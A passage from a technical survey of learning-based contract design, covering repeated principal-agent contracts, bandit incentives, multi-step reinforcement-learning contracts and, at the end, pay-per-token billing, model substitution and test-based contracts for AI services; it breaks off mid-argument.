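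If the agent has little regret of this kind, the principal can use a simple method. She forecasts the state with a calibrated algorithm, meaning that about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of being moderate turn out to be moderate. She then offers the best contract for that forecast, plus a safety margin in case the agent settles for an action up to $\varepsilon$ worse than his best. In the example, an 80% forecast leads to a bonus of $(1+\varepsilon)/0.8$, or 1.375 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Because her offers depend on past states and not on the agent's past actions, he can't get better terms by slacking, so even a far-sighted agent should do what is best for him in the current round.

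The proof groups the rounds by what the agent's behaviour reveals about his information. Within a group, his action and the contract stay the same, so the group amounts to a single round with a common prior, in which the probabilities are the actual frequencies of the states. Calibration keeps the forecast close to those frequencies. The principal's loss per round is then of order

$$\varepsilon + \frac{\text{agent's regret} + \text{forecast error}}{\varepsilon}.$$

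If forecasts are perfect and the agent's regret is 0.0001, a margin of 0.01 makes both terms 0.01. But forecasts improve slowly. With three possible states, the best choice of margin and forecasting grid gives a bound that shrinks like $T^{-1/24}$, so it falls by less than half over a million rounds.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows nothing useful beyond the forecast. If he may know more, the principal's regret need not vanish. It is then limited by the payoff she would lose by guarding against unknown private information, even with a common prior. Both sides must also see the state. Camara and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption for contracts, because if the agent works and succeeds, nobody learns whether he would have succeeded without working. A principal who saw only her own payoffs would have to base her offers on the agent's behaviour, which would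 give him a reason to manipulate them.

### Choosing between agents who plan ahead

With several agents, the principal can use their wish to be hired again as an incentive. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024) gives the example of a college endowment that chooses either an index fund or one of $k$ fund managers in each round. The chosen manager gets a fixed share, say 10%, of any return above the index. The endowment sees only his return, not his effort or the returns the others would have made. The managers care about all $T$ rounds, and their beliefs about the market may be wrong.

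The endowment wants to do as well as if it had given the best manager a guaranteed contract for all $T$ rounds. An ordinary bandit algorithm instead guarantees that it will do about as well as the best manager, given the effort each manager actually made. A manager with a guaranteed contract might have made more or less effort.

Collina and colleagues close this gap by requiring the selection rule to be monotone, so that a better return for a manager in one round never lowers his chance of being chosen later. Suppose effort $a$ produces a return of $a$ and costs the manager $0.1a^2$, and he is paid a tenth of the return. With a guaranteed contract he maximises $0.1a - 0.1a^2$, so he chooses an effort of 0.5 and gains 0.025 a round. Under competition, raising his effort to 0.6 costs him 0.001 now, which is worthwhile if it raises his chance of being hired in one later round by more than about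 four percentage points. He would never go below 0.5, because that would reduce his gain now and could not improve his chances of being hired later.

Competition therefore makes every manager work at least as hard as he would under a guaranteed contract. The endowment earns nearly as much as the best manager actually returns, which is at least what he would have returned with a guarantee. So its policy regret is no larger than the ordinary regret of its selection rule. For the rule that Collina and colleagues use, this is at most $2\sqrt{k}\,(\ln k)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}$. With four managers and 360 monthly reviews, the bound is about 1 a round, the highest return the model allows, so it is uninformative over those thirty years.

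The guarantee covers equilibria in which managers respond to the market but not to their rivals' past actions. Collina and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists. There may be other equilibria that the guarantee doesn't cover, including ones in which managers collude to put in less effort.

### Forgiving the agents' debts

A manager paid a share of the excess return owes money when he does worse than the index, which violates limited liability. The endowment can keep a running total of each manager's share of gains and losses and settle it after the last round, forgiving the debt if the total is negative. But a manager who expects to end in debt no longer gains from small improvements.

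The endowment can prevent large debts by choosing managers with a no-swap-regret algorithm. If a manager had lost a lot for the endowment, it would have gained a lot by using the index fund in every round it gave him, since the index fund brings in zero relative to itself. The endowment would then have had high swap regret. So on average no manager's tab ends far below zero, and with a share of 10% his expected debt is about a tenth of the endowment's swap regret. Forgiving that debt barely changes his incentives. Low swap regret, which protected an agent against the principal in the previous section, therefore also helps the principal keep her agents out of debt.

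The algorithm also has to be monotone, and the standard no-swap-regret algorithm is not. Collina and colleagues adapt a newer one, but they show only that its regret per round eventually vanishes, not how fast. The managers receive all their pay at the end. Paying them as they go would need a monotone algorithm with low swap regret over every final stretch of rounds, and the researchers know of none.

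### Paying an agent to try options

In other settings the principal can see what the agent does but doesn't know what he likes. For example, an online shop sees what a customer buys and can offer discounts on particular products. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who doesn't know her own or the agent's average payoff from each of $K$ options. In each round she offers a payment for one option, and the agent, who knows his own payoffs, takes whichever option is best for him given that payment.

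| option | agent's own payoff | principal's average reward | smallest payment needed | principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The smallest payment that gets the agent to choose an option equals the difference in value to him between that option and his favourite. The principal finds it by repeated halving. For option C she offers 0.5, which he accepts, then 0.25, which he refuses, then 0.375, and so on. Twenty offers per option are enough even for a million rounds. She then adds a tiny amount to each payment and runs a standard bandit algorithm on her rewards minus the payments. Her regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, which is close to the best possible. It grows more slowly than the $T^{2/3}$ regret of learning what share to pay when effort is hidden, because each choice the agent makes shows clearly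 whether her offer was high enough.

The method breaks down if the agent is also learning what he likes. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) considers an agent who takes the option whose average payoff so far plus payment is highest. His averages change as he tries options, so the smallest payment that will get him to choose a given option changes too. An average over 100 tries can move by at most about 0.01 on the next one, so the payment settles for options he has tried often. The principal's algorithm occasionally returns to poor options instead of dropping them, because this makes later searches for the right payments easier.

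The agent may also experiment for no visible reason, and a single experiment can mislead a search by halving. Liu and Ratliff's algorithm therefore repeats the search several times, tests the results and uses the median to decide which options to keep. The principal has to know a limit on how often the agent experiments, which in their model falls roughly like $1/\sqrt{t}$ over the rounds $t$.

The table shows how the principal's regret grows with $T$, leaving out logarithms and the number of options. The last column gives the loss per round over a million rounds, assuming the constants are 1.

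| agent | regret | loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| knows his payoffs, never experiments | $\sqrt{T}$ | 0.1% |
| follows his averages, never experiments | $\sqrt{T}$ | 0.1% |
| knows his payoffs, sometimes experiments | $\sqrt{T}$ (earlier method: $T^{11/12}$) | 0.1% (32%) |
| follows his averages, sometimes experiments | $T^{2/3}$ | 1% |
| uses a no-regret algorithm | $T^{3/4}$ | 3% |

No method can do better than $\sqrt{KT}$, so the first three rates are nearly optimal. It is not known whether $T^{2/3}$ can be improved for an agent who both learns and experiments. The last row comes from a second 2024 paper by Scheid and co-authors. Its guarantee requires the agent to have low regret over every stretch of rounds in which the payments stay the same. According to Liu and Ratliff, this excludes ordinary shoppers, who go by their average past experience and don't explore strategically.

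### Choosing the worker by auction

Principals often choose workers by auction, and the candidates may have to invest before they know who will win. For example, an advertiser pays for a well-designed ad before bidding for a slot, and he can't recover the money if he loses. This discourages investment, although the platform also benefits from good ads. In *Auctions with Contract Design*, Bu, Jin and colleagues (July 2026) let the platform pay the winner a reward proportional to the quality of his ad, which the platform measures after showing the ad.

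Their main result is that as the number of bidders grows, the best reward approaches the full value of the quality to the platform. An ordinary principal who passed on the full value would keep nothing, but here the platform gets the money back through higher bids. Suppose the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, two advertisers with good ads value the slot at 10 and 9, and a good ad is worth 2 to the platform. Without a reward, the winner pays 9. With a reward of 2, they bid 12 and 11, and the winner pays 11 and gets 2 back. The platform still nets 9 from the auction, but an advertiser who hasn't invested in a good ad can't add the 2 to his bid. If the runner-up hasn't invested, the winner keeps part of the reward, which is one reason the result needs many bidders.

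This resembles selling the project to the agent, which limited liability rules out in the basic model. The bidders accept the risk of paying for a slot and getting a poor result, and competition sets the price. The best reward is the same whether the winner pays his own bid or the next-highest bid, as long as all bidders follow the same strategy in equilibrium. Under that strategy, an advertiser makes the larger investment only if he values the slot highly enough. Bu and colleagues also show that the reward always brings the platform more revenue than an ordinary auction.

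### What the principal has to know

| | knows in advance | sees in each round | what the agents must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| no common prior | the agent's costs, the possible states | the state | use all the information their behaviour reveals |
| competing agents | a contract to offer | the chosen agent's return | not react to what rivals did |
| paying for options | how the agent chooses, how often he experiments | his choice, her own reward | take what looks best, apart from limited experiments |
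| auction with a contract | costs and likely results of each effort level, how bidders' values are distributed | bids, the winner's quality | follow the same equilibrium strategy |

The principal with competing agents needs to know the least. She doesn't need to know the managers' costs or their beliefs about the market, and her guarantee holds however the market behaves. But it only guarantees that she does nearly as well as the best manager would have done under the contract she started with. If that contract's 10% share is a poor one, the method doesn't help her find a better one. The platform in the auction can work out the right reward, but it has to know how much each level of effort costs and what that effort usually produces.

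## How are payments set when the work takes many steps?

In the models so far, the work done in one round rarely changes the work to be done in the next. But on a building site, a crew that rushes the foundations spends the next month repairing them instead of starting on the walls. When a client pays stage by stage, both the client and the crew therefore have to consider how each stage affects the work that remains.

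Computer scientists describe such jobs as Markov decision processes. At every step the job is in some state, such as having sound foundations or cracked ones. Someone chooses an action, which brings a reward or a cost and moves the job to a new state. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and the action. A policy names an action for each state, and the best policy earns the highest total over the whole job. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that finds good policies by trial and error.

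In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the principal offers the agent a new contract in every state. The agent's action is hidden from her, as usual, but its outcome now determines the next state as well as his pay and her reward. Each of them tries to maximize their total payoff over all the steps.

### How later pay changes the first offer

In their example, the agent can idle at no cost and produce a good outcome with probability 0.1, or work at a cost of 4/5 and raise the probability to 0.9. A good outcome is worth 14/9 to the principal, and a bad one is worth nothing. If she pays $t$ for a good outcome, the agent works when $0.9t - 0.8 \ge 0.1t$, so a payment of 1 is enough. On average, she then keeps $0.9\,(14/9 - 1) = 0.5$ and the agent gains 0.1. If she pays nothing, he idles and she keeps about 0.16 on average.

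Now suppose the job consists of two such tasks, and the first outcome decides in which of two states the second task starts. Let $v_G$ be what the agent expects to gain from the second task after a good first outcome, and $v_B$ what he expects after a bad one. He works on the first task if

$$0.9(t + v_G) + 0.1v_B - 0.8 \ \ge\ 0.1(t + v_G) + 0.9v_B, \quad \text{or} \quad t \ge 1 - (v_G - v_B).$$

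If the principal will pay 1 for a good outcome in either state, the agent expects to gain 0.1 in both, and the first payment also has to be 1. Over the two tasks, the principal earns 1 and the agent earns 0.2.

If the principal will pay nothing for later work after a bad first outcome, the agent expects to gain 0.1 from later work after a good first outcome and nothing after a bad one. A first payment of 0.9 is then enough, because a good outcome also gives him the chance to earn that 0.1. If the better-paid work came after the bad outcome, as it might when a client pays generously for repairs, the principal would have to offer 1.1.

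The general calculation uses the linear program for a single task, but replaces the payment $t_j$ in the agent's constraints with $t_j + v_j$, where $v_j$ is his expected later gain after outcome $j$. The principal uses this program to find the cheapest payments that get the agent to take each action. She then picks the action that gives her the highest expected total profit, now and later.

### Threats that she would not carry out

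A principal who threatens to pay nothing after a bad start earns about 1.06 instead of 1 if the agent believes her. (Ivanov and colleagues give 1.04 because they value the unpaid state at zero, although an idle agent still produces a good outcome there one time in ten.) But after a bad start, she would earn 0.5 by paying 1 and only 0.16 by paying nothing. An agent who knows this will not believe the threat, so he will not work on the first task for 0.9.

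She could get the same 1.06 by promising a single prize of 2 for two good outcomes in a row. This promise has the same weakness, because after the first good outcome a prize of 1 would be enough to keep him working, so she would be tempted to cut the prize to 1.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of policies in which, from every state the job could reach, each side's plan for the rest of the job is a best response to the other's. This rules out threats and promises that a party would rather break when the time comes. In the example, the equilibrium payment is 1 in every state.

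The threat also works poorly when the agent makes mistakes. Even a hard-working agent ends up in the unpaid state one time in ten by bad luck, and mistakes make this more likely. If he idles by mistake on more than about one in six first tasks, the principal earns less with the threat than by paying 1 everywhere. A learning agent may well make mistakes that often, because he has to try actions to find out what they do.

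### Finding the equilibrium

The textbook method is to start with the last step, where there is no later pay to consider, and work backwards. Ivanov and colleagues use an algorithm that does this implicitly. It starts with any set of contracts, such as never paying anything, and computes the agent's best response to every offer he might receive, assuming that the principal will follow her current contracts later. It then computes her best contracts given those responses, and repeats the two calculations until nothing changes.

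Suppose that in the example a good second outcome is worthless to the principal after a bad start, so she has no reason to pay for it. On the first pass, the agent expects no later pay, and the algorithm sets the first payment at 1. It also sets the second payment correctly, at 1 after a good start and nothing after a bad one. On the second pass, the agent takes the second payment into account, and the first payment falls to 0.9, its equilibrium value. Each pass settles at least one more step, counting back from the last, so a job with ten steps needs at most ten passes.

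Ivanov and colleagues also claim that every pass brings the principal's estimates closer to the equilibrium, and that stopping early therefore does little harm. Their proof is doubtful because it treats taking a maximum as a linear operation. The bound on the number of passes does not depend on that proof.

If the job has no last step, the algorithm can run forever. In another example from the paper, a job switches between two states, and the principal earns 1.5 for every switch. The probability of a switch is 0.9 if the agent makes an effort and 0.1 if he idles. Effort costs him 1 in state A and 2 in state B, and both sides value each further step 10% less. If the agent expects no pay later, a payment of 1.25 for a switch gets him to make the effort in A, so the principal offers that and pays nothing in B. This makes A worth more to him than B, since even if he idles there he collects the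 1.25 one time in ten. He now wants 1.65 to leave A, which is more than the principal earns from the switch. She stops paying, he stops expecting pay, 1.25 is enough again, and the cycle repeats.

This cannot happen if the principal sees the actions. She then reimburses the agent for exactly what the action costs him, including any later gains he gives up. In the two-task example she would pay 0.8 for work, and he would gain nothing at any step. Her contracts therefore never change how he values a state, and a single pass is enough, whether or not the job ends. Hidden actions are harder to handle because the agent gains 0.1 on each task, and he takes such future gains into account when he decides what to do now.

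### Letting neural networks learn the contracts

A large job has too many states to calculate one by one, and the principal may not know its probabilities. Ivanov and colleagues instead train two neural networks. One estimates the principal's total earnings from getting the agent to take a given action in a given state as cheaply as possible. The other estimates what each action is worth to the agent, excluding the immediate payment. A linear program then turns these estimates into payments, so the networks don't have to represent the jumps in profit that ordinary networks blur.

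One test used a simulated ten-stage project with 1,023 states. In each state the agent chose between high and low effort, and the costs and rewards were random. After training, the principal faced an agent who always responded optimally. Over three such projects, with five runs on each, she earned about 2% less than in the equilibrium, even though she aimed for the right action in only about 90% of states. The errors were probably in states that the project rarely reached or where the choice mattered little.

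The method has two limitations. During training, the principal can read the agent's own estimates, which a real employer could not do. The test agent also had no flaws, so the test doesn't show how the contracts would work on an agent that is still learning.

When the work takes many steps, the cheapest payments can also fail if the principal slightly misjudges the agent's gains. If her error is at most 0.01, she can guard against it by making the wanted action better for him by a margin of 0.02. On a single task, this raises the payment from 1 to 1.025 and costs her about 0.02 on average. Without the margin, the agent might stay idle, which would cut her profit from 0.5 to 0.06.

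Ivanov and colleagues call these extra payments nudging. Nudging gets expensive over a long job because errors about late steps also distort the estimates for early ones, which then need a larger margin. Their bound on the cost grows with the square of the number of steps. With an error of 0.001 a step and the probabilities in the example, the bound is about 0.14 for ten steps and 12.6 for a hundred. If the profit is 0.5 a step, that is 3% of the total profit from the shorter job and 25% from the longer one.

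*Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Jibang Wu and four co-authors, uses nearly the same model, with payments that depend on which state comes next. The principal finds the lowest payments by working backwards from the final step. If she must also learn the environment, she aims for low regret compared with the best contracts for the whole job. The paper studies single-step jobs first. In longer jobs, if she sees only outcomes and knows nothing about the agent's actions, her regret must grow at least as fast as in the one-step problem, with every possible next state counting as an outcome.

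### A fixed budget for bonuses

A navigation app would like some drivers to try quieter roads. It can see which road each driver takes, but its budget for rewards is limited. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who may add bonuses to the agent's rewards in particular states, as long as the bonuses she announces total no more than a budget $B$. Unlike the principals in the contracts above, she doesn't subtract the bonuses from her own payoff, and she seeks the best result she can get within the budget.

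One of their examples comes down to three routes:

| route | agent's own reward | principal's reward | bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent's favourite | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| compromise | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| principal's favourite | 6 | 5 | 2 |

With a budget of 1, the principal puts the whole bonus on a stretch of road that only the compromise route uses. The agent is then indifferent and takes the compromise route, which raises the principal's reward from 2 to 3.5.

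Choosing the best bonuses within a budget is NP-hard when there are many states. Suppose chance picks one of many small tasks, and task $i$ costs the agent $c_i$ and is worth $v_i$ to the principal. She has to decide in advance which tasks to put bonuses on. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. The problem is easier if she can slightly exceed her budget. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an algorithm for jobs that branch like a tree and never return to an earlier state. If the principal may spend 1% or 10% more than her budget, it earns at least as much as the best plan within the budget. Their algorithm for jobs without randomness also needs a slightly larger budget, and it comes within a small error of the optimum.

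Both run in polynomial time, but the bound for trees contains the cube of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted overrun. For a thousand states, two actions, two branches per state and an overrun of 10%, the bound is about $4 \times 10^{15}$ steps, too many for an ordinary computer. Like the contracts for visible actions, the algorithm relies on the fact that a bonus with no waste leaves the agent exactly as well off as he was without it, so the plan for one branch doesn't alter what he wants in another.

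### Several attempts at one task

Sometimes the steps are parts of one task, and the principal pays only for the final result. Tomer Ezra, Michal Feldman and Maya Schlesinger study contracts for such sequences of actions in a 2026 SODA paper. These contracts differ from those for combinations of actions discussed earlier, where the agent chose all his actions before seeing any result.

An agent can need a smaller share of the reward when he sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Suppose success is worth 1, and the agent can make up to two attempts, each of which costs him 0.1 and succeeds half the time. If he has to decide on both attempts in advance, the second raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75, so he needs a share of 0.4 to agree to it, and the principal keeps 0.45 on average. If he sees the first result before deciding, he makes the second attempt only after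 a failure, when it succeeds with probability 0.5. A share of 0.2 is then enough for both attempts, and the principal keeps 0.6 on average.

The agent saves money by stopping after a success, so the principal can pay him a lower share. If her contract assumed that he commits in advance, she would pay twice what she needs to.

### An agent with the wrong picture of the job

An agent who plans several steps ahead relies on his beliefs about where each action leads, and these can be wrong. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, the principal knows the true probabilities, while the agent acts on his beliefs. She minimises her expected payment under the true probabilities, subject to constraints that use his beliefs.

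In the single task above, suppose the agent believes that work leads to a good outcome 70% of the time, when the true rate is 90%. A payment of 1 no longer gets him to work, so the principal has to offer 1.33, which leaves her 0.2. If he instead believes that work always succeeds, 0.89 is enough, and she keeps 0.6. He expects to gain 0.09 but on average gains nothing. In the paper's simulations, with five states, three actions and three steps, mismatched beliefs gave the principal higher profits on average than shared ones. She promised more but paid out less, because many of the promises were for outcomes that the agent thought more likely than they were.

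The principal usually doesn't know what the agent believes. In a simulation, she has a list of 300 possible sets of beliefs, including the true one. In each of 200 episodes, she draws one set at random, in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, and offers the contracts that would be best if it were true. She then updates the probabilities based on what the agent does. She consistently found his true beliefs when episodes had three steps, but sometimes didn't when they had one, because the agent rarely visited some states and different beliefs would have led to the same behaviour in the others.

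When the true beliefs were removed from the list, the principal never settled on one set, though her losses were lower when the list contained close substitutes. The paper proves no guarantees. It also assumes the principal sees every action. If actions were hidden, it would be much harder for her to tell a mistaken agent from a lazy one.

### Paying several learners to cooperate

Reinforcement learners who share an environment often end up in a social dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and all are worse off. Ivanov and colleagues start with the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

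A benevolent outsider could pay each player 1 when both cooperate. Neither player then gains by defecting alone. But if both are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone, so independent learners may well get stuck defecting. To prevent this, she also promises 2 to a player who cooperates while the other defects. Cooperating is now at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player does. Because both cooperate, she pays only 1 per player and never has to pay the 2.

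They apply the same idea to the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth 1 to it and a coin of the other colour 0.2. The two earn most in total if each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish agents pick up everything. The principal wants the highest total at the lowest cost. Unlike in the team contracts discussed earlier, it sees all the actions.

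Ivanov and colleagues first train the principal's recommendations and payments centrally. They then train new agents from scratch, each for its own reward plus the payments. Three baselines show how much the payments achieve:

- Selfish agents receive no payments.
- Fully cooperative agents maximise the total directly.
- In the constant-share scheme, each agent receives a fixed proportion of the rewards, set so that the total cost equals that of the learned payments.

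On a 7×7 grid with 50 steps, the total during training matched that of the fully cooperative agents, and the principal paid just over 30% of it. The new agents came close to both figures and followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of states. The constant share cost the same but produced a significantly lower total, because it paid too much in some states and too little in others.

These payments come from outside the game. In 2023 Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell instead studied agents who make binding contracts with each other. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a rule for moving rewards between the players, and the others accept or refuse. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule could be that a player who defects alone pays the other 2. The lone defector would then get 2 instead of 4, and cooperating would again be at least as good as defecting. Two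 cooperating players would pay nothing, and both would accept the rule because it raises their payoff from 2 to 3.

Binding contracts can cost nothing, but someone must enforce them, and the agents must be able to pay, which limited liability rules out for a principal's contract. In this work, a human also wrote the payment conditions for each game in advance, so the agents chose only one number. The constant-share baseline of Ivanov and colleagues is only loosely based on these contracts. It adds outside money and uses no hand-written condition, so its poor result is weak evidence of how well binding contracts would work.

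### Agents of unequal ability

A payment rule that suits two equally skilled agents can leave a less skilled one with very little. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies a principal who collects everything the agents earn and pays all of them the same share, which she can change at every step. Each agent has a hidden skill level that multiplies its rewards, pays a fixed cost to take part, and can refuse the contract.

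The share affects the total only by changing what the agents do, so a fairer division need not shrink the total. The researchers compare five arrangements. Without a principal, the agents keep everything. A greedy principal maximises her own profit. A fixed share of two thirds would split the proceeds equally, before costs, between a principal and two equally able agents. On top of her profit, the principal gets a bonus for what the agents collect in the fourth arrangement, and a penalty for differences in wealth between all three parties in the fifth. The table gives averages over five runs, using the bonus and penalty weights for which the paper shows learning curves. Equality is 1 when all the parties end up with the same wealth.

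| | Coin Game: total | equality | poorest gets | Gather-Trade-Build: total | equality | poorest gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no principal (agents only) | 44.6 | 0.95 | 18.0 | 171 | 0.93 | 63 |
| greedy principal | 3.4 | 0.20 | −0.2 | 135 | 0.85 | 18 |
| fixed share of 2/3 | 45.5 | 0.95 | 11.2 | 181 | 0.92 | 38 |
| bonus for agents' output | 43.0 | 0.85 | 6.9 | 190 | 0.86 | 32 |
| penalty for inequality | 45.5 | 0.99 | 14.7 | 306 | 0.91 | 76 |

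Tłuczek and colleagues do not report the shares the principal learned. In the Coin Game, however, the principal and the two agents had almost equal wealth under the inequality penalty, so the agents together must have ended up with about two thirds of the net total.

The fixed share did just as well on the total there, without any learning, and the penalty's advantage was that the poorest party got 14.7 instead of 11.2. In Gather-Trade-Build, a game in which agents collect resources, trade them and build houses, the penalty with a weight of 0.1 produced a far higher total than anything else. However, the results at that weight varied a lot between runs, and five runs are too few to tell whether the gain is reliable. With weights of 1 and 1.5, the totals were 152 and 174, below the fixed share's total.

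### When the learners have not settled

All these methods compute payments for an agent who responds well to them, but a learning agent takes time to learn how. Tłuczek and colleagues describe a principal who adapts faster than her agents. She quickly cuts their share to zero, because agents who have not yet learned to refuse a bad offer keep working for almost nothing. Once they learn to refuse, production collapses. The principal exploits slow learning much as she would with a free-fall contract, except that she didn't plan for the collapse. To avoid this, the researchers make her learn much more slowly than the agents.

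Penalising inequality alone doesn't remove the problem. If the principal cared only about equality, a contract that every agent refused would be ideal for her, because all three parties would have nothing. Her objective must still include her own profit so that she has a reason to keep production going.

Slow learning by the principal doesn't help if the agents she trains with behave differently from the ones she later pays. When Ivanov and colleagues repeated their Coin Game on a 3×3 grid with 20 steps, the total during training was again close to the best possible, and payments of about 30% seemed to be enough. But newly trained agents fell short of that total and did no better than under the constant share. They had found ways of playing that earned them 5% to 10% more than the recommended ones. The likely cause is a training shortcut that made each agent follow either all or none of the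 recommendations in an episode, whereas the new agents could follow some and ignore others.

Raising the payments in each state by 10% of the total reward brought the agents back to the best possible total and increased how often they followed the recommendations from about 80% to 90%. Raising the constant share by the same amount still left the total below the best possible. The problem was not visible in the training results and appeared only when the researchers trained agents that had not encountered the principal before and were free to look for a better deal.

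## How can a buyer pay for AI work judged by noisy tests?

A hospital that pays an AI company to summarise medical notes sees only the summaries, so it can't tell whether a poor one came from a weak model or from bad luck. The hospital is the principal, the company is the agent, and the company's choice of model is the hidden action.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) calls payment per token the predominant scheme among cloud providers. In October 2026, *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar) still described auto-renewing contracts and pay-as-you-go access as typical. Under these schemes, a provider that quietly runs a cheaper model keeps the savings. A provider that charges by the token can also overstate how many tokens an answer took.

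### Checking the bill

A provider can overstate tokens without changing the answer, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. In an example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and doubles the bill. Competition makes this more tempting, because a provider that advertises a price 20% below its rivals' and reports 25% more tokens earns the same from each answer and wins customers with the lower price.

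Buyers could demand to see the probability that the model gave to each token. Many false splits would then look impossible, because providers usually let a model choose only among the most likely next tokens, which together cover a fraction $p$ of the probability. Finding the longest split that still looks possible is NP-hard, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens and reports the result only if it looks possible. With a small Llama model and 600 prompts from a public chat site, the program overcharged by up to 11.2% when $p$ was 0.99, 1.8% when $p$ was 0.95 and 0.28% when $p$ was 0.90. It worked only at settings that make the model's choices unusually random, such as those for creative writing.

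Charging by the character removes the provider's incentive to misreport how it split a text into tokens. If two splits of the same text had different prices, the provider would report the more expensive one, so the price can depend only on the text. Since one possible split is into single characters, the price of a text has to be the sum of the prices of its characters. A provider can keep its average revenue by setting the price per character to its old price per token times the average number of tokens per character.

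Under this scheme, longer answers still bring in more money, and a cheaper model still costs less to run. It also doesn't help when providers charge for text the buyer never sees, such as the long reasoning some models produce before they answer. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could pad this hidden reasoning with irrelevant text, and calls for audits of the token count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents one such audit for false splits. A trusted outsider queries the provider repeatedly, is certain to detect misreporting eventually, and has only a small chance of ever accusing an honest provider.

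### Checking which model answered

Finding out which model wrote the answer is harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests the methods a buyer can use, with special attention to providers that run a compressed copy of the promised model. Such a copy stores the model's numbers less precisely, so it needs less memory and computing power.

Earlier classifiers could tell the writing of different companies' models apart about 98% of the time, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to separate four models from their compressed copies, and these did no better than chance, at about 50%. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because a provider can instruct it to give a different one. Checking for an exact match with a copy the buyer runs also fails, because honest providers'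 answers never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies, even with all randomness switched off.

Exam scores are little more informative. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 got 78.2% and its compressed copy 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues then tried a statistical test that compares many answers at once. When the provider sent just 20% of requests to the compressed copy, the test detected this about 5% of the time, which is also how often it wrongly flags an honest provider.

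Token probabilities are much better evidence, but the buyer needs her own copy of the model and a provider willing to disclose the probabilities. Secure hardware can certify which model is running, but the provider has to install it. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output speed by less than 3%.

Newer audits examine companies that resell access to other firms' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found widespread model substitution among the unofficial resellers it audited, but that doesn't show how often model developers do it themselves. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78% of swaps to a different model, 8% of cases in which the provider slightly changed the randomness setting, and 61% of cases in which the same model switched between low and high reasoning effort. A flag therefore doesn't prove a swap, though a buyer who paid for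 careful reasoning may also object to reduced effort.

### Paying on a weak test

To get the better model, the buyer only has to make it more profitable for the provider to run. She can do that with a test far too weak to prove that the provider used a worse one.

Suppose the promised model passes the buyer's check 80% of the time and a cheaper one 60%. A single pass is weak evidence that the promised model ran, since it raises even odds to only 4 to 3. Let $b$ be the extra cost of running the promised model. By the bonus formula for an agent who can only work or shirk, the buyer has to pay $b/(0.8 - 0.6) = 5b$ for a pass and nothing for a failure, or $0.8 \cdot 5b = 4b$ on average.

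Statisticians call a rule that decides between two explanations of some data a hypothesis test. Let model 1 be the cheaper model and model 2 the promised one, and let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that an answer from model $i$ gets score $j$. The test accepts an answer with score $j$ as the promised model's work with probability $\psi_j$. A false positive occurs when it accepts an answer from the cheaper model, and a false negative when it rejects one from the promised model. Their probabilities are

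$$\mathrm{FP} = \sum_j q_{1j}\psi_j \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{FN} = 1 - \mathrm{TP}, \quad\text{where}\quad \mathrm{TP} = \sum_j q_{2j}\psi_j.$$

The total variation distance between the two models is the largest value of $\mathrm{TP} - \mathrm{FP}$ that any test can achieve. It is 0 if each score is equally likely under both models and 1 if the models never produce the same score. In the example it is 0.2.

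To turn a test into a contract, the buyer pays $B\psi_j$ for score $j$, where $B$ is the largest payment she might have to make, or her budget. The promised model then earns the provider an extra $B(\mathrm{TP} - \mathrm{FP})$, which has to be at least $b$. The smallest sufficient budget and the expected payment that goes with it are

$$B = \frac{b}{\mathrm{TP} - \mathrm{FP}} = \frac{b}{1 - R} \quad\text{and}\quad B \cdot \mathrm{TP} = \frac{b}{1 - \rho}, \quad\text{with}\quad R = \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}, \quad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{FP}}{\mathrm{TP}}.$$

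Dividing any contract's payments by the largest one gives a test, so every contract comes from a test. The test with the smallest sum of errors gives the lowest budget, and the test with the smallest ratio $\rho$ gives the lowest expected pay. In the example, $R$ is $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$ and $\rho$ is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$, which again gives a budget of $5b$ and an expected pay of $4b$.

With only two scores, the same contract achieves both goals. With more scores they can conflict. Suppose the buyer can tell an excellent answer from one that merely passes:

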